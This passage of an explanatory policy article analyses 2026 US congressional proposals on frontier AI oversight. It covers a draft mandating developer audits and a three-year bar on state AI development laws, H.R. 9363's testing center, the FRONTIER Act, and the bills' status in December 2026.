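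The center could order extra audits, such as after a serious incident, and could see the auditors' full reports on request. These powers go far beyond its current ones, but it could not license individual models or veto a release. The draft's closest equivalent is the Attorney General's power to seek a court order enforcing the rules, which might delay a model whose developer had not published the required report.

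Like H.R. 9363, the draft would prohibit any government from using information that companies share with the center to regulate them. Unless the sponsors fix it, this ban would undermine the rest of the draft. The center's duties under the same section include reviewing audits and referring problems to the Attorney General, and a company could argue that the government had to ignore its audit. A court would probably let the specific duty prevail over the general ban, but developers would have a defense to raise in the first lawsuit.

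The draft would also fund the center differently, authorizing $100 million a year and letting it charge fees to auditors and large developers. The center could spend the fees without a further appropriation, but its work would then depend partly on payments from the companies it oversaw. The fees could not exceed the center's costs.

### The bar on state laws

For three years, states would be unable to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". They could still apply general laws, such as those on fraud or negligence, and could regulate how people and companies use AI products after release. State attorneys general could choose to receive the audit reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules.

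The bar would probably displace at least part of California's 2025 frontier AI law. The draft shares many of that law's thresholds and deadlines, so most of the federal rules would be familiar to the companies. The main addition would be compulsory audits.

The sponsors justify the bar in the draft's findings by arguing that AI development needs uniform federal oversight because it matters to the national economy and international competition. Without the bar, a company would have to follow different rules in each state for a single model sold everywhere. This is a reasonable argument for one set of rules, but only if the federal rules are at least as good as the ones they replace.

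The timing makes that doubtful. As drafted, the bar would take effect immediately, but large developers would have a year to publish their plans and hire auditors. During that year, states could not enforce their own requirements for such plans, and the federal ones would not yet apply. Every main part of the system would expire at the end of the third year, so the audits would run for only about two years.

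Tech Times reported that labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, even though Trahan is a Democrat. It describes the draft as a freeze on state consumer protections, which overstates the text somewhat, because the draft makes exceptions for general laws and for products already on the market. But the line between developing a model and deploying it is hard to draw, because companies keep training models after release, and they would have good reason to argue that a state rule regulates development and is therefore blocked.

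A safety group objected instead that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Removing the bar on state laws would therefore not satisfy all the critics, and stronger federal rules might lose Republican votes.

### Does the center depend on the wider package?

H.R. 9363 does not bar state laws or require audits, and Congress could legally pass it on its own. The sponsors have also started to divide the wider draft. On July 23, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the wider draft.

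The FRONTIER Act would set audit, transparency and incident-reporting requirements that increase with the developer's size. Its sponsors' summary also presents it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The dispute over state laws has therefore moved with the audits to a separate bill and is not part of H.R. 9363.

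In the discussion draft, the auditors mostly depend on the center, which licenses them and receives their reports. A law built on that model would need a center with many more staff. This also explains much of the gap between $20 million and $100 million a year, because a center that supervises auditors needs more money than one that only runs voluntary tests.

The two efforts may also be linked politically. Obernolte leads both, and the center is popular with both parties, so negotiators might hold its bill back to make a larger package more attractive. Supporters of the center would then have a reason to accept limits on state laws that they would otherwise oppose, but the center could be left without a law if the larger deal failed. There is no direct evidence that anyone has chosen this strategy, but the House does not appear to have taken up H.R. 9363 in the five months after the committee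 unanimously approved it.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. By early October, however, AI legislation had stalled ahead of the November election, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election* (2026).

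In the Senate, S. 3952 still appears to be with the Commerce Committee. Cruz, the main opponent of the 2024 bill, now chairs the committee and so largely decides which bills it considers.

Cantwell's position has also changed. On October 7 she published a framework of six principles for advanced AI, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents as a guide for both legislation and executive action. Stiffler's *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026) reports that the framework calls for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasizes the role of federal testing.

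In February, Cantwell cosponsored a bill under which all testing would be voluntary. She may still support it as a first step, but as a senior Democrat who wants mandatory standards, she has less reason to settle for a center that companies can ignore. The framework is a statement of principles, so it has no effect until someone turns it into a bill.

Congress could also act through the annual defense bill, which is how it passed section 22A in 2020. The House passed its fiscal 2027 version in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing that version with the Senate Armed Services Committee's.

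Negotiators do not appear to have released a final text by early December. They can add provisions that neither version contains, as the institute's supporters hoped they would in 2024. The final bill will normally need votes from both parties in the Senate, which favors additions that both parties have supported, such as the center. But leaders can also leave out anything that a few influential members oppose, and in 2024 opposition from a handful of Republicans was enough to keep the institute out of the bill.

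H.R. 9363 could also pass on its own. House leaders could use the fast procedure for bills with broad support, which requires a two-thirds vote. The Senate could then approve it quickly only if no senator objected. Otherwise, Senate leaders would have to spend floor time on it, which they rarely have in December.

All of these bills will lapse when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, unless they have become law. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it will have to start over, and the 29–0 vote will not count. The committees may have new chairs with other priorities. The center can stay open without any of the bills.
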